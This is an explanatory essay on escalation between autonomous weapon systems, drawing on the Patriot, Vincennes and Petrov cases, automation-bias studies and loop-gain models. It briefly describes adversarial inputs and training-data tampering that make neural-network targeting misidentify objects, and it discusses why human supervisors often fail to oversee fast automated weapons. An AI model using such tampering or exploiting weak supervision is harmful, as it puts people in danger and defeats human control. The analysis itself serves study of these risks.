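# Escalation and Retaliation Between Autonomous Military Systems, and Whether Restraint Can Stop It

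## Escalation, autonomy and restraint: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles, and both armies in the war in Ukraine now fly drones that software steers in the last seconds of an attack. When two opposing forces both rely on such systems, one machine's action may trigger another's before any person has reviewed either. A small mistake could then grow into a larger fight or, at the extreme, a "flash war", a hypothesised escalation too fast for people to intervene. Nobody has shown that a war has ever begun this way. Concern about it is based on reasoning, games and simulations, and real incidents that resemble parts of this process.

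An invented example shows how restraint can go unrecognised. Two countries, North and South, each keep an armed patrol drone over a disputed strait. The North's drone misclassifies a flash of sunlight off the South's drone as a missile launch, fires and misses. The South's drone is programmed to return fire at any aircraft that shoots at it. Two seconds later it fires back and also misses. Meanwhile, an officer in the North who saw the mistake on video has ordered a halt, so the North's drone stops shooting but keeps circling. The South's drone now detects an armed aircraft in range that fired a moment ago but is not firing now. That aircraft may be out of missiles, manoeuvring for a better shot, or holding back on purpose. The South's software cannot tell which, and it has no instruction for responding to deliberate restraint, so the drone fires again.

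### What counts as escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research institute RAND, treats the thresholds of escalation as existing in the participants' minds rather than in objective reality. For example, during NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation. A machine that counts shots or estimates damage is therefore not measuring escalation, though it may be measuring something that often accompanies it.

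A conflict can escalate by three routes:

- Escalation is deliberate when a side crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.
- It is inadvertent when a side acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on its opponent, as when United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950 and brought China into the war.
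- It is accidental when nobody intended the act at all, as when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940.

Historians of the Korean War long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records, which *Dangerous Thresholds* cites, suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south. Historians took decades to identify this threshold, which commanders in 1950 would have had to recognise in advance.

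The bombing of London shows how the routes to escalation can combine. The bombing was an accident, but the Royal Air Force chose to raid Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. An automated response, meaning a reaction to a detected act without a fresh human decision, changes the second step and does not fit neatly under any of the three labels. In the strait, the North's shot was an accident, while the South's reply followed from an order that somebody had written for a real attack. The closest case in the RAND scheme is a state that escalates on purpose because of a false report, which the monograph likens to accidental escalation.

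The same monograph calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". The axiom can still apply to automated systems, since people write their rules, but they write them before seeing the case to which a rule will apply. The familiar image of an escalation ladder also fits these systems poorly, because it implies that escalation takes effort and cannot happen by accident. *Dangerous Thresholds* instead compares escalation to descending a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

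### Deterrence, crisis stability and the security dilemma

Deterrence means convincing an adversary that acting will leave it worse off than not acting. A state can deter by threatening punishment, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. It can also deter by denial, for example with missile defences good enough to make a barrage pointless.

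Both methods work on an opponent who is making a choice. They do not directly address inadvertent escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that in such cases the opponent has not noticed that there is a choice, and must be made aware of it before threats can be useful. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training, and rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and how military units may use force. These remedies can work against each other. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and reassurance that prevents a misunderstanding may persuade an aggressor that it can get away with more. An automatic counterattack, for example, helps deterrence by making punishment nearly certain, but it also delivers the same punishment for a shot that nobody meant to fire.

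Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two air forces lack it if they park their aircraft in the open within each other's reach, because whoever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground. Hardened shelters would restore some stability. The incentive to strike first can exist even when neither government wants a war.

The security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, or at least more afraid. A state that buys armed drones to guard its coast may lead its neighbour to buy its own, leaving both more exposed. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software makes it harder to tell them apart. Two drones can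 have the same airframe, camera and computer but run software that permits different actions, and a rival cannot see that difference in photographs.

### Degrees of human control

Writers usually distinguish three levels of human control over a weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement once it has begun.

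The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it picks its own target and uses force against it without human intervention, and the United States military's policy directive defines the term in much the same way (both definitions appear in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*). The operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a gun that fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain bearing can qualify.

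Human control varies by degree and from one task to the next, so the three labels are approximate. One drone may navigate by itself while its pilot chooses the target, and another may fly to a place that a person picked and then choose what to hit there. Supervision also depends on a working link and enough time to intervene. If a weapon fires after four seconds but its supervisor needs ten to understand the screen, the supervisor is nominally on the loop but cannot judge in time whether to stop it.

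### Interception, counterattack and widening

Debates about automated defence often fail to distinguish three functions that have quite different effects on an opponent. Interception destroys or diverts an incoming weapon. Counterattack strikes the source of the fire, such as a gun, ship or launch site. Widening extends the response to targets that had no part in the original attack.

When a ship's gun shoots down a missile, the attacker loses the missile but usually no people, so it has little to avenge. Interception is the simplest form of deterrence by denial. The system only has to establish that the object is an approaching weapon, though mistaking an airliner for one would be catastrophic.

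To fire back, the machine must also work out where the shot came from and who was responsible, and its fire kills people or destroys equipment on the other side, perhaps on the other side's territory. Artillery forces already use radars that quickly trace a shell back to the gun, but these radars don't show who was responsible.

Widening is commonly divided into two forms. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls it vertical escalation when a side turns to new kinds of weapon or new classes of target, and horizontal escalation when it carries the conflict into new territory. A system that answers one missile by attacking every launcher within 50 kilometres has gone well beyond defence, even if its manufacturer calls it defensive. Allowing a system to intercept automatically therefore does not justify allowing it to counterattack, still less to widen the conflict. In the strait, the South's drone had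 a rule for counterattack only. If its orders had stopped at interception, the encounter would have ended with one wasted missile.

### What is in the field in late 2026

Interception is the oldest and most common use of autonomy. Since the 1970s, navies have relied on radar-guided guns with automatic modes, such as the American Phalanx, because a person cannot react in time to a missile skimming the sea. Active protection systems on tanks, such as the Israeli Trophy, automatically fire at incoming rockets, and land-based air defences such as Iron Dome can also pick targets automatically. On computer networks, defensive software cuts off an infected machine or blocks a hostile address without waiting for an analyst. Nearly all of these defences target the incoming weapon.

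Loitering munitions are attack weapons that circle over an area until they find something to hit. Their autonomy varies by model, as does that of the small drones in Ukraine, where heavy jamming has pushed both armies towards onboard software. Typically, an operator finds and designates the target, and the software stays locked on to it for the final seconds, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times describes it as routine on both sides. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides when to use the technology. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a module for as little as $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times.

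Larger aircraft are also gaining autonomy. The US Air Force has received its first uncrewed jets for experiments alongside crewed fighters, and it describes the uncrewed jets as semi-autonomous. Software that only proposes targets for a person to approve is decision support, a separate category. Reports say Israeli systems in Gaza work this way, but the Israeli military disputes even that description of its tools.

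The best-documented claim that an autonomous weapon killed people whom no human had chosen concerns a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated and reported on 24 August. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. According to the account in Hindustan Times, one drone's software selected the target, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Investigators recovered an Nvidia minicomputer with unencrypted data, including terrain images and code specifying what the drone should attack.

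That is good evidence by the standards of the subject, because it comes from the drone itself and not from inference about how it flew. But the people who examined the wreckage were mostly Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the identity of the hardware, but this is not evidence about the targeting.

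Reports of the strike differ on how autonomous the drone was. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* both present it as fully autonomous. Yet The Insider makes clear that human operators picked the petrol station and the software picked only the final target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has written that the Russian technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation, and Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* includes this qualification. She called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a *Russian* drone with fully autonomous targeting. 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, which got the story through an Austrian newspaper, called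 it the first documented case in the world.

Other claims have weaker evidence. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that Ukrainian drones without operators may have killed Russian soldiers in a trial about two years earlier. The source is drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down fighters in Libya the year before, but its wording is clearer about what the munition could do than about who chose the targets. A News rightly warns that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

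Machines have probably begun to make the final choice of target in some attacks, but none of these accounts describes a machine returning another machine's fire. The accounts are relevant to the first half of the encounter over the strait, but they include no observed case of the second half, the exchange of fire.

### Why a system may not return restraint

Reciprocating restraint means holding back in response to an opponent who has held back. People often fail to do this, and an automated system may fail for reasons that are easier to specify.

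An autonomous system may not detect an opponent's restraint. An attack produces signs such as a flash, a radar track or a burst of traffic, but an opponent that has decided not to attack looks the same as one that is reloading. A program that recognises objects such as propane tanks has no category for a commander's change of mind.

An autonomous system may have no rule for responding to what it detects. The South's drone could well have logged that its opponent had been silent for thirty seconds, but the log entry would not have changed the drone's behavior unless somebody had written an instruction to treat silence as a reason to stop shooting.

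An autonomous system may also be out of contact with anyone who could change its orders. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas and could not receive a recall order, so a ceasefire signed while they were in the air would not have stopped them. Designers accept this because an enemy cannot jam a link that does not exist, and a drone that transmits nothing does not reveal its operator's position.

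Contact with a person matters so much because it can make up for both a drone's failure to recognise restraint and gaps in its orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's sensors recognise a pause correctly 80% of the time and that its orders cover the situation half the time. On its own, the drone returns the restraint in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. Suppose also that an operator's link works 90% of the time and that, when it does, the operator reads the pause correctly and intervenes soon enough 70% of the time. The operator then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases. If the drone and the operator fail independently, both fail in 0.6 × 0.37, or about 22% of cases, and the drone returns the restraint in the other 78%. Jamming the link reduces that figure to 40%. Assuming independence overstates the benefit, since the same blurred image may mislead both the software and the operator.

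Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, quoted by 24ur, doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy, and the article adds that a human pilot can hesitate at the last moment while an algorithm cannot. This seems correct for a cheap image classifier, but it is too strong as a claim about software in general. A programmer can instruct a machine to wait, and it will do so without anger or fatigue if its sensors detect the conditions for waiting. Whether a machine reciprocates restraint depends on what its designers enabled it to sense, what rules they wrote, and whether anyone can still communicate with it.

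## False alarms and misidentified targets

An exchange of fire can start with a response to an attack that never happened, as in the encounter over the strait, even if every later shot follows orders correctly. No documented fight between autonomous systems began this way, but air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake, and a Soviet warning system once falsely reported incoming American missiles.

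### From a sensor reading to a shot

Before a defensive weapon fires, a radar or camera detects and follows an object, and software classifies it by its speed, height, path or shape. A person or a preset rule then decides whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for making that decision in the American Patriot missile system. Semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while automatic mode leaves the operator on the loop, able only to stop a launch. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had by then known the system for more than 35 years.

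Classification software tends to fail in conditions its designers did not expect. Hawley calls such software brittle, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a lower and much more cluttered part of the sky, where the same logic has many more chances to misidentify an object. Software trained on example images has a similar weakness when the light, the weather or the enemy's equipment differs from those images.

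An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes false inputs that a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, misidentifies with high confidence. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can build in errors before the weapon is deployed. An enemy would normally use these methods to hide an attack, but a third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a reason to fake an attack.

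Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. An air-defence crew in doubt can ask a headquarters with a wider view of the sky, if the link works. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the links between American air-defence systems in Iraq were so poor that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

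### How rare errors add up

If an autonomous system has a 0.1% chance of wrongly attacking in any one encounter, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). A fleet of 100 drones that each met ten other aircraft a day would reach 1,000 encounters in one day.

How far a commander should believe an alarm depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose that an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. In a million checks, it would detect 99 of the 100 real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real, because the system makes far more checks when there is no attack than when there is one.

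A much larger share of alarms are real when attacks are common. If one check in 100 coincides with a real attack, as might happen in the middle of a war, 91% of the same detector's alarms are real. A rule to fire at every alarm may therefore be sensible in wartime but reckless in a tense peace, and someone has to set the software for the current situation.

These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any actual weapon. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because machines that run the same software have the same flaws. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2007 software fault that disabled the navigation and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters when they crossed the International Date Line. Such correlation makes errors happen together without changing their average number. In the extreme case, 1,000 drones meet the same conditions at once and either all fail or none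 does. The chance of any wrongful attack then falls from 63% to 0.1%, but a failure would mean 1,000 simultaneous attacks, which hardly any opponent would take for an accident.

Shared software also makes a second detector less useful for confirming an alarm. A second alarm from an independent detector with the figures above raises the chance of a real attack from 9% to about 99%, but if both detectors run the same program on the same image, the chance stays close to 9%.

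### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. That is one wrongful shootdown for every 20,500 flights, many of which probably never came near a Patriot battery. But two of the eleven Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against allied aircraft.

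The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

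The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found something wrong at almost every step:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
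- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew nevertheless complied with their rules of engagement.

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18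 that happened to be there.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

A third incident looks more like the encounter over the strait. A Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The automated system's error did provoke an attack, but a pilot chose to carry it out, and both parties were on the same side and could sort out the mistake afterwards.

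### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers for air defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles launched, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

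Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, later said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to establish that the aircraft was not joining the attack (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In the middle of a gunfight, the captain was treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, states that another American warship, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless seconds before the launch. It also states that the airliner was transmitting a civilian code throughout, while men on the Vincennes reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

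The crew's mistake also appeared in the first official statements. Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The navy's own investigation found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Anyone in Tehran trying to work out whether the attack was an accident would have been comparing Iran's own records with a false American account.

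Iran accused the United States of shooting the plane down deliberately. Washington denied this, apologised and offered compensation to the families, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports. The case is a weak example of escalation through machine error, although an essay on the Australian defence website The Forge presents it as one. The investigation found that the ship's crew had misread the data. As evidence of escalation, the essay cites Ayatollah Khomeini's call to fight America and decades of bitterness, but no military retaliation. Seven weeks after the plane was shot down, Iran was about to begin a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

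### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, had a "funny feeling", and reported a malfunction instead. He had reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

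Arab News credited Petrov in September 2026 with preventing a retaliatory nuclear strike. Nobody can know that he did, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. But another officer who judged the odds to be even, as Petrov did, could reasonably have passed the alarm on. Petrov said that nobody would have criticised him for doing so and that they were lucky to have had him on shift.

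### Does a human supervisor solve the problem?

People who want to keep a person between the alarm and the weapon usually cite Petrov, but the Patriot crews are the standard example of why relying on that person can fail. Army investigators blamed the 2003 shootdowns partly on automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes, missing problems that the system had not flagged and following its advice against their own training.

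Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this effect in a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft with obscured features and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. After each test answer, most received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

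Participants switched in 23% of the rounds when they could. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The differences are modest, and switching answers is not necessarily bias, since a person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. Some direct evidence supports Horowitz and Kahn's reading. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, which suggests that some of the switching is ordinary deference to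 an adviser. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because the military personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and have no reason to do it differently. That argument is less convincing for Patriot crews, whose training had taught them to trust one particular machine.

Supervision is hard even for a sceptical operator. An American general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that the official requirement for human control has often meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more oversight and control. The army started teaching crews to question the system, but Hawley reported in 2017 that it had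 not made training much longer and that crews still made similar mistakes when a test departed from the script.

A supervisor who sees only a machine's output is a poor check on it. Petrov could judge the satellite warning against his own idea of what a real first strike would look like. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute to decide, a radio relay and the screen that was misleading them.

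Defenders of automation can reply that machines do not panic, but a machine can still misidentify a target if its criteria are wrong. According to Pentagon sources in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the sailors on the Vincennes were overwrought and misread correct data. A simple program comparing successive altitudes would have registered that the plane was climbing. The Patriot software, however, classified a Tornado as a missile because its criteria were wrong. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Designers could have used a timer to impose that delay instead of relying on the crew.

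Waiting also lets some real attacks through, and more of them when attacks are common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a short wait exposes 90% of the false alarms among the 1,099 in the earlier calculation but comes too late to stop 5% of the real attacks. Waiting then prevents about 900 wrongful engagements but lets about five attacks through. In the wartime version, with an attack in one check out of 100, the same wait prevents about 890 wrongful engagements but lets nearly 500 attacks through. A commander who expects to be attacked will be tempted to remove the delay, but that expectation is most likely to be wrong in a crisis in which no one has yet fired.

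## How two automatic responses can amplify each other

A mistaken shot remains an accident if nobody returns fire. If the other side's system fires back and the first system then fires again, the size of the original mistake soon matters less than how strongly each side responds.

### The loop gain

Suppose side A answers an attack of size y with one of size a·y, and side B answers an attack of size x with one of size b·x, where a and b are the two sides' response ratios. Size can mean shots, warheads or damage, as long as both sides are measured on the same scale. If A opens with an attack of size 1, B answers with an attack of size b, and A answers that with one of size a·b. Each round trip multiplies the size of A's attack by the loop gain, G = ab, so n round trips multiply it by G^n.

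Let a = 1.05 and b = 1.2, so that the gain per round trip is G = ab = 1.26. One side responds only 5% more strongly than it was attacked and the other only 20%, but the attacks grow about tenfold in ten round trips (1.26^10 ≈ 10.1) and a hundredfold in twenty. If a = 1 and b = 0.8, the gain is 0.8, and the attacks shrink to about a tenth of their original size in ten round trips. All of A's attacks then add up to no more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the first one, however long the exchange continues.

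Whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two sides' response ratios, so moderation by one side may not be enough to stop it. If A always answers with 10% less force than it received and B with 40% more, each full round multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. A's ratio would have to fall below about 0.71 for the exchange to die out.

If each of the two drones over the strait fires one shot for every shot fired at it, the gain is exactly 1. The firing continues at the same rate until one drone scores a hit or runs out of ammunition. The fight grows only if something raises the gain above 1, such as an instruction for every drone within range to join in. A system that only intercepts has a response ratio close to zero.

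### Constant hostility and Richardson's arms race

Rivals also act without fresh provocation. Let hA and hB be the constant amounts that A and B add in every round, whatever the other side does. Then x = hA + a·y and y = hB + b·x. A steady level x* must satisfy both equations, so substituting the second into the first gives

x* = hA + a(hB + b·x*), and therefore x* = (hA + a·hB)/(1 − G).

Suppose each side fires one unprovoked shot per round, with a = 0.8 and b = 1. A settles at 1.8/0.2 = 9 shots per round and B at 10, so most of the shots are replies. Raising a to 0.9 roughly doubles these levels, to 19 and 20. At a gain of 1 the formula divides by zero, and above 1 it gives a negative number of shots. In either case the exchange never settles and grows with every round.

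The English mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations of this kind. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, present them in a form that, with m and n for two of the constants, reads

dx/dt = k·y − m·x + g
dy/dt = l·x − n·y + h

The variables x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The constants m and n measure how much the burden of its own weapons holds each country back, and g and h measure its hostility. The first country stops changing its level when x = (k/m)·y + g/m, which is the equation for x above with k/m as the response ratio and g/m as the constant hostility. The loop gain is therefore kl/(mn), and Richardson's condition for stability, mn > kl, means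 that the gain is below 1.

PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* quotes the economist Ron Smith, who notes some evidence that such models describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well. Annual budgets are very different from exchanges of fire that last seconds. However, Richardson thought that people follow fixed traditions and mechanical instincts, a description that fits a preset rule better than a government.

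Faria and Martynyuk also add a delay to each country's reactions. They prove that even with a gain below 1, a long enough delay makes the arms levels swing instead of settling. If m and n are 1 per year and k and l are 0.8, the gain is 0.64, but their formula still gives a limit of about ten and a half months for the delay. They conclude that beyond some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

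These equations don't support so strong a conclusion. The instability depends on the model also delaying each country's reaction to its own arsenal. If only the reaction to the rival's arsenal were delayed, a gain below 1 would guarantee stability however long the delay. Still, the result is a useful warning against assuming that slower reactions are always safer.

### How many round trips before a person intervenes

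The number of round trips before a person intervenes is the human delay divided by the loop time, which is how long one round trip takes. If each drone over the strait needs two seconds to answer, the loop time is four seconds. If a supervisor needs a minute to notice the firing, understand it and stop it, the drones complete 60/4 = 15 round trips first. With a gain of 1.26 per round trip, the exchange grows 32-fold in that time. In the same minute, two human crews that took five minutes over each answer would not have completed one round trip.

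Halving the supervisor's delay to 30 seconds would limit the growth to less than sixfold. Keeping the delay at a minute but lowering the gain to 1.1 would limit it to about fourfold.

Speed alone does not make an exchange grow. With a gain of 0.8, the same 15 round trips shrink it to less than 4% of its original size, and a faster loop ends the fighting sooner. Fast automated responses are dangerous in this model only if the gain is above 1 or if the few exchanges that occur are already intolerable.

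### Loops outside war

In 2011 someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory searched Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011). Eisen watched the prices and worked out how the sellers were setting them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a competitor, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's (The Register, 2011).

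Each daily round of repricing multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds take the more expensive copy from about $2.2 million to $23,698,655.93, the peak that Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* gives for 18 April. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. The correction did not necessarily change the multipliers. With the old multipliers, bordeebook's price would have climbed back to its peak in about 51 days.

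Profnath's program always undercut its competitor, and nothing in that rule looks dangerous. The danger was visible only to someone who knew both rules.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was faster and much more complicated. American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. Staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their summary, which appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), begins with a large investor selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

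High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They soon resold what they had bought, which raised trading volume, and the investor's program responded by selling faster. As human buyers held back, the high-frequency traders began trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Then an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover, even though the investor's program kept selling for about another six minutes.

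By a rough calculation from the 9% rule, the loop between selling and volume would feed itself (a gain above 1) if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts of further trading (1/0.09). Traders who pass the same contracts back and forth can create that much volume, but these figures do not establish that the gain stayed above 1 throughout the crash.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the investor's importance, which it had an obvious interest in doing. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume in that market and that its own systems had worked as designed.

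It is also unclear how far the fast traders' programs drove one another during the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared second-by-second trading records from that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. An earlier draft concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. The same behaviour had been harmless earlier in the week, when there were enough other buyers. If that is right, loop gain depends on the situation as well as the software, and a weapon that behaved well in peacetime could still amplify a clash in a crisis.

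People can form such loops without any computers. *Two Eyes for an Eye*, by Shergill, Bays and colleagues, describes a 2003 experiment in which six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. The experimenters told each person to apply exactly the force he or she had just felt, and neither person knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn over eight turns, so each person's response ratio was about 1.38 and the loop gain was 1.38², or about 1.9. Matching the force exactly would have produced a loop gain of 1.

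The researchers then asked 12 other people to match a force that a machine had applied to one of their fingers. They used too much force when they pressed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the machine. Shergill and colleagues conclude that when people produce a force themselves, the brain discounts the sensation by about half, so they believe they are only returning the force they received.

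This was a tiny experiment with low stakes, and its 38% figure should not be applied to artillery, but the mechanism matters for automated systems. A side that judges its own strikes by what it intended and its rival's by the damage they did could escalate while trying to match them. Software that measured both on the same scale might match strikes more accurately than people would, as the joystick did in the experiment.

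### The flash war hypothesis

The best-known academic statement of the flash war argument is Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots. They imagine a severe political crisis in which two rivals have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because the swarm may otherwise be destroyed before it can respond. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could then set off a counterattack, which the other swarm would answer.

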